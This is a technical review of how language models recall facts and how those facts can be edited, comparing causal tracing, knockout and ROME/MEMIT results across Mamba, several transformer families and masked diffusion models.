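Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer, training length, dataset (a text collection called the Pile) and context length of 2,048 tokens. But Pythia comes in two versions, one trained on the original Pile and the other on a copy with duplicates removed. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), 300 billion tokens amount to just under one pass through the original, or about 1.5 passes through the copy. Some facts would therefore have appeared a different number of times in each version's training, and the number of exposures strongly affects how much a model stores. A repeat of the comparison should use the version whose data match Mamba's.

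Mamba predicts text better than Pythia. Gu and Dao measured a perplexity of 6.22 for Mamba and 6.73 for Pythia on held-out text from the Pile. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Mamba also averaged 63.3% on six common-sense and language tests, compared with 59.1% for Pythia. If Mamba also assigns higher probabilities to the facts it has learned, an edit has to change those probabilities more.

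Two Mamba blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer. Mamba-2.8b has 64 blocks and Pythia-2.8b has 32 layers, so block 45 in Mamba corresponds in relative depth to layer 22 or 23 in Pythia.

### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing, also called activation patching, finds out which internal states matter for an answer by copying them from one run of the model into another. It takes three runs:

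1. In the clean run, the model reads "Michael Jordan professionally played" and predicts "basketball". The researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the subject with another one that has a different answer. The model reads "Pelé professionally played" and predicts "soccer".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Pelé prompt again, but the researchers replace one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the saved state from the Jordan prompt. Everything after that point runs normally, so the replacement can affect all later computation.

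The indirect effect of the replaced state is the share of the lost probability that it brings back:

IE = (*p*_patched − *p*_corrupted) / (*p*_clean − *p*_corrupted)

Each *p* is the probability of "basketball", the clean run's answer. Suppose the model gives it 80% in the clean run, 2% in the corrupted run and 41% in the patched run. The indirect effect is (41 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 0.5. A value near 1 means this one state is enough to restore the answer, and a value near 0 means it makes almost no difference by itself.

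Meng and colleagues, who developed the method for GPT models, corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject. Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped subjects instead, because noise can push a model into states that never occur with real text. But swapping can only reveal information that distinguishes the two subjects. Jordan and Pelé are both athletes, so the states that carry "athlete" look the same in both runs, and restoring them changes nothing.

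Causal tracing also measures activity, not weights. If a state matters, some weights at or before that point must have produced it, but the trace alone doesn't show which ones.

### An early site and a late site

Sen Sharma and colleagues averaged the indirect effect over 400 facts that the model knew, drawn from six relations such as the capital of a country or the maker of a product. In both models, the effect was high at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers (the early site) and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers (the late site).

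A strong late site is unsurprising, because by then the hidden state contains most of the answer. The early site is more informative, because restoring the state at "Jordan" brings back much of the answer even though the model has not yet processed "professionally played". The model has evidently begun to gather facts about the subject before it reaches the words that specify which fact is needed.

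The researchers restored the outputs of individual components, ten neighboring layers at a time, to find out which parts of each layer were responsible. In a Mamba block, one path carries information between tokens through a short convolution and the state-space layer, and the other is a gate that works on each token separately. The block multiplies their outputs and passes the result through an output matrix, *W*ₒ.

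| Component restored | Effect at the last subject token | Effect at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer MLP | Strong | Little |
| Transformer attention | Little | Strong |
| Mamba state-space path | Little | Strong |
| Mamba gate | Very weak | Weaker still |
| Mamba block output | Strong | Strong |

Mamba's state-space path behaves like attention, but no Mamba component plays the role of the transformer's MLP, which matters at the early site but not at the late one. The gate is the closest match in where it acts, but its effect is small. Someone editing facts can therefore target a type of component in a transformer but not in Mamba.

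Mamba separates the two stages by depth instead. Hidden states at the last subject token had a strong effect up to about block 46 and almost none after it. At the end of the prompt, the effect jumped to 1 after the same block, a sharper division than in Pythia. An editor can therefore still choose a block that belongs to one stage, even though the same kind of matrix takes part in both.

### Which matrix does the recalling?

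The researchers also tested the components by cutting paths. They restored the hidden state at the subject, as before, but held one component's later outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. If the restored state no longer recovered the answer, its effect must have passed through that component. At the early site, before about block 27, cutting the block output reduced the effect most, followed by cutting the gate and then the state-space path. At the end of the prompt, cutting the block output or the state-space path sharply reduced the effect in blocks 47 to 50.

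Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that *W*ₒ matters most at both stages, but this test alone can't establish that. Cutting the output also cuts both paths that feed it, as they note, so it should do at least as much damage as cutting either one. To isolate *W*ₒ, they subtracted the separate effects of the gate and the state-space path from the effect of the output, and a clear effect remained at the early site.

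The remainder has another possible explanation. A block's output is fixed once its two paths are fixed:

output = *W*ₒ(*s* ⊗ *g*)

Here *s* comes from the state-space path, *g* comes from the gate, and ⊗ multiplies them entry by entry. Restoring both *s* and *g* would restore the output exactly, without any separate contribution from *W*ₒ. Because the block multiplies them, restoring both can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each alone. The leftover effect may therefore mean that recall needs the two paths in combination. If so, a fact that someone wants to remove would not be stored in one matrix of the block.

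### Rewriting facts with ROME

Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME, the rank-one editing method, to three matrices in Mamba, editing one matrix in one layer at a time. The matrices were *W*ₐ (which feeds the state-space path), *W*g (which feeds the gate) and *W*ₒ. In Pythia, they edited the MLP's second matrix. Each test used the first 2,000 cases in CounterFact, with requests such as making Emmanuel Macron the president of England.

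They combined efficacy, generalization and specificity into one score using the harmonic mean, which a single weak result pulls down. In Meng and colleagues' original results for GPT-2 XL, ROME reached 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on generalization and 75.4% on specificity, for a score of 89.2. If specificity had been 20%, the ordinary average would have been 72, but the harmonic mean would have been about 43.

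Edits to any of the three Mamba matrices could succeed in early and middle layers, but *W*ₒ gave the best overall score and the best generalization, with competitive specificity. The other two were less dependable:

- Edits to *W*ₐ generalized poorly in the early layers, so the new answer often failed to carry over to rewordings.
- Edits to *W*g generalized well in the early layers, but efficacy and generalization dropped suddenly at some middle layers.

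Within a block, *W*ₐ and *W*g receive the same input, so ROME uses the same key for both. Differences in key overlap therefore can't explain why edits to one generalized better than edits to the other in the early layers. The route the new value takes is a more likely cause. A value written through *W*ₐ first passes through the convolution and the recurrent state, where nearby tokens can alter it, while one written through *W*g only scales what the state-space path already contains.

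For *W*g and *W*ₒ, overall score and generalization fell after about layer 43. Tracing suggests this is because Mamba passes information about the subject to later tokens around blocks 43 to 48. Not much of a new value added to the subject's hidden state after that would reach the end of the prompt. In this case, tracing correctly indicated where edits would stop working. Meng and colleagues likewise found that edits at the last subject token in GPT models worked best in the middle layers.

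Sen Sharma and colleagues judge edits to Mamba's *W*ₒ to be similar in generalization and specificity to edits of transformer MLPs. They present the comparison as curves across layers and don't test whether the two models differ at their best layers. The results suggest that ROME works on both architectures, but they don't show which one can be edited more cleanly.

The tests fall well short of showing that an edit is safe. The researchers evaluated each edit separately, so the results don't show what happens to earlier edits after a hundred more. They didn't report whether the edited models still wrote fluently or kept their general abilities. They inserted false facts but didn't try to remove true ones, so they didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring back the original answer.

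### Larger changes cause more distortion in both

The only other test of weight edits on Mamba seems to be in an appendix to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024). The paper studies collateral damage from edits, mainly in a two-layer transformer that had learned invented facts about entities arranged in rings. When an edit moved an answer by one place around the ring, the model's recall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. Moving it by two places lowered accuracy by about 67 points with ROME and by 49 to 58 points with MEMIT.

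The months of the year form a natural ring, so the paper next edited facts about them in two full-size models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mamba-2.8b. The prompts asked which month comes a given number of months after another. Both models represented the months internally in a circle, which MEMIT distorted more when the new answer was further from the right one.

This suggests that Mamba's recurrent design doesn't protect related facts from a large change. But the Mamba test measured only the distortion of internal activity, not efficacy, specificity or general ability. The paper's general-knowledge benchmark needed a model trained to follow instructions, which Mamba-2.8b is not. The two models also differ in size and training, so we could learn little about architecture by comparing their amounts of distortion.

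### How models read a fact out of a subject

Sen Sharma and colleagues also compared how the models get from everything they have gathered about a subject to the one attribute the prompt asks for. In earlier work on transformers, Hernandez and colleagues had found that a simple linear formula can sometimes replace this step:

*F*(**s**, *r*) ≈ *β J* **s** + *b*

**s** is the subject's hidden state, *r* is the relation, and *F* is the model's full computation from **s** to its answer. The matrix *J* describes how small changes in **s** change the output. The researchers estimated *J* and the offset *b* by averaging over only five examples of the relation, such as five companies and their headquarters. They used a search to choose the scale *β*, the rank of *J* and the layer that supplied **s**.

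Faithfulness is the share of facts for which the formula gives the correct answer when it replaces the model's own computation. Of 26 factual relations, 10 had faithfulness above 50% in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. A difference of one relation is too small to attribute to architecture. In both models, the formula did badly on relations with many possible answers.

An auditor could apply a faithful formula to a subject's hidden state to predict the model's answers for the whole relation. In most cases, these predictions would not be reliable for either model. Failing to find a fact with a linear formula also does not show that the fact is absent, since the models answer correctly in some more complicated way.

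### Attention knockout in a model without attention

Researchers use causal tracing to find which states matter and attention knockout to find which connections between tokens matter. In a transformer, for example, they can zero out the attention weight from "Tower" to "in" and see how far the probability of "Paris" falls.

Mamba has no such weights, but it has an equivalent. Unrolling the recurrent update from the beginning of this report gives the output at token *q* as a sum over the tokens up to *q*:

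*y*_q = Σₖ *M*_qk *x*ₖ,  where *M*_qk = *C*_q (*A*_q *A*_q₋₁ … *A*ₖ₊₁) *B*ₖ

The coefficient *M*_qk measures how much of token *k*'s input reaches token *q*, so setting it to zero should cut that connection.

Mamba's convolution makes it harder to block information flow between two tokens. Before the recurrent update, Mamba-2.8b mixes each token's input with those of the three tokens before it. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the input for "in" therefore already contains some information from "Tower". Cutting the recurrent connection between them doesn't remove that information, and a nonlinear function after the convolution makes it hard to subtract. When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut only the recurrent connection, Mamba could often still use information from the disconnected token.

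They used a blunter method instead. For a chosen token, they replaced the input to the state-space path with its average over 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles. This blocks the token's information from reaching any later token through that path. They did this on 700 facts, in windows of ten layers:

- Blocking the subject did damage in two ranges. One was in the earliest layers, where the model assembles a name from several tokens. The other was in layers 43 to 48.
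- Blocking only the last subject token did the most damage around layers 20 and 21, which suggests that the model needs to have recognized the full name by then. The effect was weaker than blocking the whole subject, perhaps because an earlier token can be more informative. "Eiffel" identifies the tower better than "Tower" does.
- Blocking tokens outside the subject, which specify the relation, cut the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in early-middle layers.

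### The same knockout on more models

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) returned to the simple cut in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* and found that it worked well enough to reveal clear patterns. They tested Mamba-1 (the original design), Mamba-2, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and several transformers. The main comparison used 672 facts from CounterFact that every model in it answered correctly, so gaps in knowledge could not explain differences in the results. Because this selection might favor well-known facts, they repeated the test on all the facts each model got right and found much the same results.

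For each fact, they cut connections from one group of tokens to the last token, across nine consecutive layers at a time. In every model, cutting the subject's connection to the last token markedly lowered the probability of the right answer, most of all in layers somewhat past the middle. In the Mamba models, the effect was strongest about 70% of the way through the network. In a model with 64 blocks, that is around block 45, which is within the range that Sen Sharma and colleagues had found with a coarser method.

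The models used the relation, meaning words such as "is owned by" that specify which fact to retrieve, at different layers. GPT-2 depended on direct connections from these tokens to the last token in its very early layers, and less and less after that. The Mamba models depended on them only in later layers.

This can be reconciled with the work of Sen Sharma and colleagues, who found that relation words mattered to Mamba in early-middle layers. They blocked information to all later tokens, while Endy and colleagues cut only the connections to the last token. Both findings can hold if Mamba first combines the relation words with one another and later passes the result to the last token.

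The timing is somewhat uncertain because the convolution can leak information about the subject into the next three tokens, which are usually relation words. Cutting the connection from those words may therefore also remove some information about the subject.

It is also unclear how typical the early use of relation words is of transformers. Endy and colleagues extended the test to Llama 3 and Mistral models. They report that all the transformers depended on the subject and made little use of the connection from the last token to itself, and that nearly all depended strongly on the first token of the prompt. They do not list early use of relation words among these shared features. GPT-2 was also trained on different data from the Mamba models, so comparing them controls for less than comparing Mamba with Pythia.

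In Mamba-1, cutting the last token's connection to itself across the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This result is still unexplained. For one example, cutting the connection in the last layer alone was enough. Similar late cuts also made Falcon-Mamba more confident, but not Mamba-2. The cuts added no knowledge, so a model can have much more information about an answer available than its output probability suggests. An audit that took a low probability as proof that knowledge had been removed could therefore be wrong.

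### Slowly decaying channels carry the subject

Mamba's state has many channels, each with its own rate of decay. Endy and colleagues write the share of a signal that survives from one token to a later one as *Ā* raised to the power ΣΔ. Training fixes *Ā*, a number between 0 and 1, and each token contributes a step size Δ that depends on the input. If the steps add up to 20, a channel with *Ā* = 0.99 keeps 82% of its signal, while one with *Ā* = 0.5 keeps about one millionth.

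The researchers sorted the channels by *Ā* and cut the connection from the subject to the last token in either the slowest-decaying third or the fastest-decaying third. Cutting it in the slow channels did almost as much damage as cutting it in all of them, while cutting it in the fast channels did little or no damage. The pattern held in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, at every size tested.

This is an architectural difference, since standard attention has no channels with fixed rates of decay. It gives an auditor of a Mamba model a smaller part of the model to monitor for facts being passed to the answer. Whether it helps with editing is unknown. Endy and colleagues suggest using their results to choose sites for edits, or fine-tuning only the slow channels, but they tested neither idea. They also call the evidence about these channels correlational. The channels carry information that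 the model has already retrieved, so disabling them might block the answer without changing the weights that supply it, and would disrupt every other fact that passes through them.

The knockout method can show that a connection matters, but not what passes through it, and it can't test the gate or other operations that work on one token at a time. Its results also depend on the window size. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the network in the smallest Mamba models, so a large drop there is weaker evidence about any particular layer. Smaller windows brought the results for small models closer to those for large ones.

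### Newer recurrent models and hybrids

So most of the evidence on editing facts in the weights of recurrent models comes from one 2.8-billion-parameter model released in 2023. No published study appears to have traced and then edited facts in the weights of a large hybrid model, or of RWKV or xLSTM, two other families of recurrent language models. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) notes that earlier studies of state-space models, including the one by Sen Sharma and colleagues, typically looked only at pure models, not hybrids.

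In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 on questions that require an intermediate step. They tried to recover the intermediate concept by translating the models' internal activity into words. Reading the recurrent state, which is the model's running memory, along with the ordinary hidden state improved recovery on at least five of six task types. In Mamba-2, the recurrent state alone was more informative than the hidden state on all six. An auditor who applied transformer tools only to the hidden states would miss some of what the model was using.

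Wang and Reid could also steer a model's output by changing only its recurrent state. In Mamba-3, however, changing the hidden state as well could undo a successful change to the recurrent state. Applying an edit in more places may therefore not make it more thorough.

Xiao (2026), in *DREAMSTATE*, trained a separate generative model to produce and edit RWKV's recurrent state, and noted that little research treats that state as editable knowledge. Like the steering experiments, this method leaves the facts in the weights unchanged.

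Changing a hybrid's running memory can leave traces that are hard to detect. Afendulev and colleagues gave two hybrids a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether "sleep" had been on it. The models correctly said no when they had only the attention cache, but often said yes when they had only the recurrent state. In the second case they still rarely accepted unrelated words, and they made a similar mistake with "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight". If an operator deleted a private passage from the attention cache alone, the model might be unable to quote the passage but still respond as though its subject had come up.

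*Who Asks, Who Answers* found that a hybrid's recurrent layers help build attention's queries, so rewriting a matrix in one of those layers to correct a fact could also change what attention looks up. The usual tests of specificity would probably not reveal this, because they use short prompts about neighboring facts. Many hybrids also have MLPs, which might be safer to edit, but nobody seems to have checked whether a hybrid's facts lie mainly there.

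A larger and fairly well-matched set of models for such tests has existed since 2024. For *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Nvidia trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same training settings. Mamba-2 scored 17 points below the transformer on MMLU, although the gap was 1.37 points between models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. A researcher using the models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens would need to select facts that all of them knew, as Endy and colleagues did, or the results would reflect differences in what the models had learned.

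## Tests across transformer families and text-diffusion models

Sen Sharma and colleagues found that a transformer and Mamba both begin to recall facts at the last token of the subject. They conjecture that this pattern comes from the training task rather than any particular architecture, and they expect future autoregressive (left-to-right) models to show it too. Such a model can't identify "the Eiffel Tower" until it reaches "Tower". Facts about the tower then help it predict the words that follow, so the end of the subject is a natural place to recall them.

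If they are right, someone editing facts could target the same token in every such model. But the conjecture concerns only the token, and Meng and colleagues had located recall in GPT models more narrowly, in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. Reading order might explain why recall happens at that token, but not why it happens in MLPs instead of attention. Researchers can test the role of MLPs in other transformer families, and the role of reading order in models that read in both directions.

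### Seventeen left-to-right transformers

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compares 17 transformers with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Five are GPT models, three come from Meta's LLaMA family and five from Qwen2.5. DeepSeek made the other four by distillation, which here means training existing Qwen and LLaMA models further on the output of its R1 model. For each model, the researchers sampled 100 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly.

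The first test was causal tracing, which added noise to the subject of the prompt and then restored the output of either attention or the MLP. The large effects came from early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and from early attention layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model distilled into it.

Next they restored the hidden state at the last subject token and severed the paths through one component at a time, as Sen Sharma and colleagues had done in Mamba. For each component, they severed the layers where its effect was most concentrated, according to the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. This gave a different answer for Qwen:

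| Model | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

The paper's explanation is that information can bypass a blocked attention layer, whereas an MLP works on one token and has no substitute. Another possible reason is that restoring an attention output can bring back the answer by any later route, including through the MLPs. If early attention in Qwen carries the subject's identity to the MLPs, which then supply the facts, restoring attention would have a large effect because the MLPs could supply those facts again. Severing attention after restoring the hidden state would do little, because that state would already contain attention's contribution, but severing the MLPs would do great damage. The results fit this account, though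 they don't prove it.

The researchers used knockout to decide between the two results. At the last subject token, they set the output of attention or the MLP to zero in five consecutive layers, without adding noise to the subject. They then measured what share of the model's 50 top-ranked output tokens matched words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, allowing for synonyms. Blocking early MLPs sharply reduced this share in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while blocking early attention did so in the Qwen model and its distilled version.

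The paper concludes that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers. Knocking out those layers shows that Qwen needs them, but not whether they store facts or prepare the input for a lookup elsewhere. The score also counts any word connected with the subject, not just the right answer. It seems unlikely that the layers prepare the input only by joining the pieces of a long name. If they did, attention should matter less for one-token subjects, but the tracing pattern persisted in a separate set of 100 facts about such subjects.

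Editing results give little reason to avoid Qwen's MLPs. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced how the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 recalls facts. They found that, at the subject's tokens, early MLPs had the largest effect and early attention had a smaller one. They then used MEMIT to change 500 facts at once in the model's MLPs, and it produced the new answer for all 500. This result doesn't show where the original facts were stored, but it weakens the recommendation in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* to target attention more than MLPs when editing Qwen models.

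### Is the Qwen pattern architectural?

Eight of the 17 models are Qwen models or descend from them, so they are closer to one independent observation than to eight. The distilled models mostly resembled the models they came from. DeepSeek's distilled LLaMA, for example, showed no clear attention effect in tracing. The cause of the difference was probably present before distillation, but Qwen and LLaMA differ in their training data as well as their design. The comparison doesn't control for that data, for example by including a Qwen-style model trained on LLaMA's text.

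To explain the pattern, the researchers compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention, tokenizer and vocabulary size, but none of these matched it consistently. For example, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both use grouped-query attention and have vocabularies of similar size (about 128,000 and 152,000 tokens), yet their tracing results differ.

Models within a family also vary more than the main examples suggest. Early attention contributed to recall in GPT-2 Large. Knockout results suggested that recall relied on early attention in the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA but on early MLPs in the 8-billion-parameter one. Results for a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were inconsistent. With only 100 facts per model, some of these exceptions may be noise.

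The evidence favors the left-to-right conjecture but is limited. Early layers at the last subject token mattered across the families, even where the component responsible seemed to vary. But the severing and knockout tests covered only that token, so they can't show that it matters more than others.

### Models that fill in masked text

Masked diffusion models offer a harder test because they don't generate text strictly from left to right. They are usually transformers, but every token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. In training, a program picks a masking rate *t* between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Its training loss is the average of

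−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(hidden token | visible text)

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. The factor 1/*t* compensates for the smaller number of hidden tokens at low masking rates.

To write an answer, the diffusion model starts with a row of masks. At each step it predicts a token for every masked position, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and leaves the rest masked for the next step. When it completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the hidden state at "Tower" can contain information from "is located in", which a left-to-right model has not yet read at that point. If recall concentrates at the end of the subject only because models read left to right, diffusion models should not show the same concentration.

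Park and Jo compared two diffusion models with left-to-right models of about the same size and depth, pairing LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. In all four models, causal tracing found an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by MLPs. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one that switched off MLPs, pointed to the same site in both diffusion models.

Restoring activity at the early site had a weaker effect in the diffusion models. Among the third of facts that each model answered most confidently, it recovered at most 86% of the lost probability in LLaMA but 31% in LLaDA, and 77% in Qwen but 53% in Dream. Differences in confidence did not explain the gap, which remained when Park and Jo compared facts that both models in a pair answered with similar confidence. On those facts, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% of LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of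 Qwen's. They conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

Most of these diffusion models started out as left-to-right models, so they are not independent tests of the conjecture. Dream's developers initialized it with Qwen2.5's weights and then trained it to fill in masks, so a site of recall in Dream may be left over from Qwen. Park and Jo tested three more pairs, but DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT also started from their partners' weights, and LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA-8B with additional alignment training. Inheriting weights does not guarantee an identical pattern, however, because DiffuGPT's strongest tracing effect was at the first subject token.

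Only LLaDA-8B provides a clean test, because its developers trained it from scratch. It has the early site, so left-to-right reading cannot be the only cause. But its site was much weaker than LLaMA's, and the gap was wider than the one between Dream and Qwen. That pattern would be expected if left-to-right reading sharpens the concentration and Dream kept some of Qwen's. The different training data of LLaDA and LLaMA could also explain it.

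*TimeROME-DLM* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite claim, that the early MLP site disappears in diffusion models. Yao and colleagues traced LLaDA across both layers and generation steps. Restoring the full hidden state had its largest effect in layers 8 to 19 of 32, early in generation, while restoring attention or MLP outputs alone had much smaller effects. But they averaged over only eight facts and restored only subject tokens, so they couldn't compare the subject with other positions. They also restored one layer at a time, whereas Park and Jo restored ten neighboring layers together because a single layer contributes too little to show a clear effect. The small MLP effects that Yao and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that the site is absent.

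One editing method adjusts the hidden state at one layer during every generation step, without changing the weights. At its strongest setting, it lowered the log-probability of answers LLaDA was supposed to forget by 83, but it also lowered the log-probability of answers the model was supposed to keep by 54.

### Edits that fail on longer answers

Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to diffusion models with few changes. To teach a model that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, they followed the prompt with one mask for each token of the new answer. They searched for a value vector that made the model predict "Inter" and "Miami" from those masks, and wrote it into the MLPs. Edits at the last subject token worked best in the diffusion models, including DiffuGPT.

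An edit counted as successful only if the model generated the new answer, which is a stricter test than the usual comparison of two probabilities. On 500 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 91% for LLaDA and 97% for Dream, compared with 99% for LLaMA and 100% for Qwen. About 98% of the answers in CounterFact are a single token long, so the nearly complete transfer these scores suggest may not extend to longer answers.

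Park and Jo therefore built another test from KAMEL, a collection of facts whose answers vary in length, with 200 facts for each length. The table gives efficacy before and after a change they made to the method:

| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected method | Qwen | Dream | Dream, corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | – | 100% | 97% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
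| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

The trouble is that diffusion models fill in an answer in steps, but the search for a value vector used only inputs in which the whole answer was masked. Once the model has filled in one token, it has to predict the others from a partly completed answer, which the search never covered. Park and Jo tested this on edits after which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from a fully masked answer. When they revealed the first correct token, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% to 53% of cases. When the new answer was "trance", which LLaDA splits into "tr" and "ance", the edited model sometimes wrote "dance" or "trit".

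The corrected method reveals a random selection of the answer's tokens at each step of the search, so that the value vector also works for partly completed answers. It also uses more search steps, but these explain only a small part of the improvement. With the same number of steps but fully masked answers, LLaDA reached 39% on four-token answers, compared with 73% for the corrected method. Even after the correction, for four-token answers, the new fact carried over to a rewording in only 36% of cases for LLaDA and 60% for Dream.

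### The question's wording becomes part of the key

The difficulty with rewordings may have a separate cause. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* examines what the early MLPs in LLaDA and Dream use as the key for a fact. The researchers masked the subject instead of adding noise to it, then restored parts of the network at the subject's position. In LLaDA, restoring attention in the first layer recovered 24% of the lost probability, restoring the MLPs in the next eight layers recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%.

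They then restricted what the subject tokens could attend to in the first attention layer. The layer kept 84% of its effect (with a standard error of about 18 percentage points) when those tokens could attend only to the words expressing the relation, such as "is located in", and 21% when they could attend only to one another. First-layer attention evidently mixes the wording of the question into the subject, and the MLPs look up the combination.

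In a left-to-right model, the key at "Tower" is the same whether the next words are "is located in" or "can be found in", because it depends only on the text up to that point. In LLaDA, the key also depends on later words, so the two wordings produce different keys. An edit based on one wording may therefore have less effect on the other, as the overlap formula in the theory section shows.

The paper treats Dream as a replication of the LLaDA results. Dream also showed a strong effect of early attention on the subject, but it was initialized from Qwen2.5, which also has early attention effects. The test that restricted what subject tokens could attend to was run only on LLaDA, so it is less certain that Dream's early attention plays the same role as LLaDA's.

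To cover more wordings, the researchers fitted one value vector to many versions of the same statement, with some of the relation's words masked or extra context added. On CounterFact, this raised generalization from 54% to 68% in LLaDA and from 72% to 99% in Dream. Specificity rose from 57% to 74% in LLaDA and fell by about one point in Dream. These scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so they are not comparable with Park and Jo's.

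The direction of the question also affects the key. When the researchers masked the subject and left the object visible, early recall moved to the object's position. Recall in LLaDA thus happens at whichever entity is visible, not only at the end of the subject. An ordinary edit did not affect recall in the reverse direction. On reversed questions, which give the new object and ask for the subject, LLaDA preferred the edited subject 22.4% of the time before the edit and 22.5% after it. Adding a separate edit for the reverse direction raised the figure to 42.0%, and using many versions of the statement raised it to 63.2%. Reading in both directions makes a reverse edit possible, but that edit has to be made separately. A developer trying to remove a fact from such a model would also need to check both directions.

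### Carrying an editor over to a new model

Writing to the last subject token is the part of an editing recipe that transfers best. It gave the best results even in LLaDA, where other subject tokens also have usable keys. In a test of 1,000 edits reported in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, writing to the first subject token instead lowered efficacy only from 98.2% to 97.5% but lowered generalization from 82.1% to 67.6%.

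The choice of layers carries over less well from one model to another. Park and Jo tried every group of four neighboring layers and selected layers 1 to 4 (counting from zero) for LLaMA, 4 to 7 for LLaDA and Dream, and 7 to 10 for Qwen. Dream's best layers differed from Qwen's even though Dream started from Qwen's weights. Many other layers in Dream also gave high efficacy, so a developer who kept Qwen's setting might not lose much, but they would have to test the new model to find out.

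The covariance *C*, which limits an edit's effect on other facts, also has to be estimated in a way that suits the new model. In LLaDA, estimating it from randomly masked text instead of ordinary text raised generalization by 2.6 points and specificity by 0.9.

Standard checks can miss the worst failures. MEMIT reaches 97% efficacy on CounterFact when applied to Dream, but two-thirds of its edits with four-token answers fail. Tests of general ability would not reveal the problem either. Park and Jo's edits to LLaDA and Dream caused no steady decline on six language and knowledge tests, even with 2,000 edits in one batch. A more useful test would require the model to write out answers as long as the ones a developer needs to correct.

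It should also include ordinary questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* tested 2,272 edits whose questions each model had answered wrongly beforehand. After the edits that covered many wordings, LLaDA gave at least partly correct answers to 33% of the original questions and 26% of the reworded ones, compared with 45% and 39% for Dream. Adding Park and Jo's partly completed answers to the search raised LLaDA's average score, which gives half credit for partly correct answers, from 0.25 to 0.43 on the original questions and from 0.19 to 0.35 on the reworded ones. The two corrections address different faults, so a developer working with a diffusion model would probably need both.

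## Whether the place where a fact is recalled is the place to edit it

If a model keeps a fact in one small, identifiable place, that place should be the best one to edit, and models whose facts are easier to locate should be easier to edit. Meng and colleagues used this reasoning to develop ROME. Causal tracing, averaged over many facts, pointed to middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, and rewriting those MLPs worked. But a successful edit at one site doesn't show how well an edit at another would have worked. If tracing is a good guide to where to edit, edits to a particular fact should succeed more often at the layers identified by tracing that fact.

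### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction in GPT-J, a 28-layer transformer with 6 billion parameters. They chose 652 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token as the tracing effect for that depth. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, one layer at a time, and calculated a rewrite score:

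(*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before)

Each *p* is the probability of the new answer, so a score of 1 means that the edit raised it to 100%.

ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J in layers 4 to 9. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to those facts still succeeded. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits did very slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

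These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at that one layer, and there was little variation left for tracing to explain. In other experiments in the paper, across several editing tasks and four methods, including MEMIT and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but adding the tracing effect still explained at most another 3.2%. Hase and colleagues also got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other measures of success.

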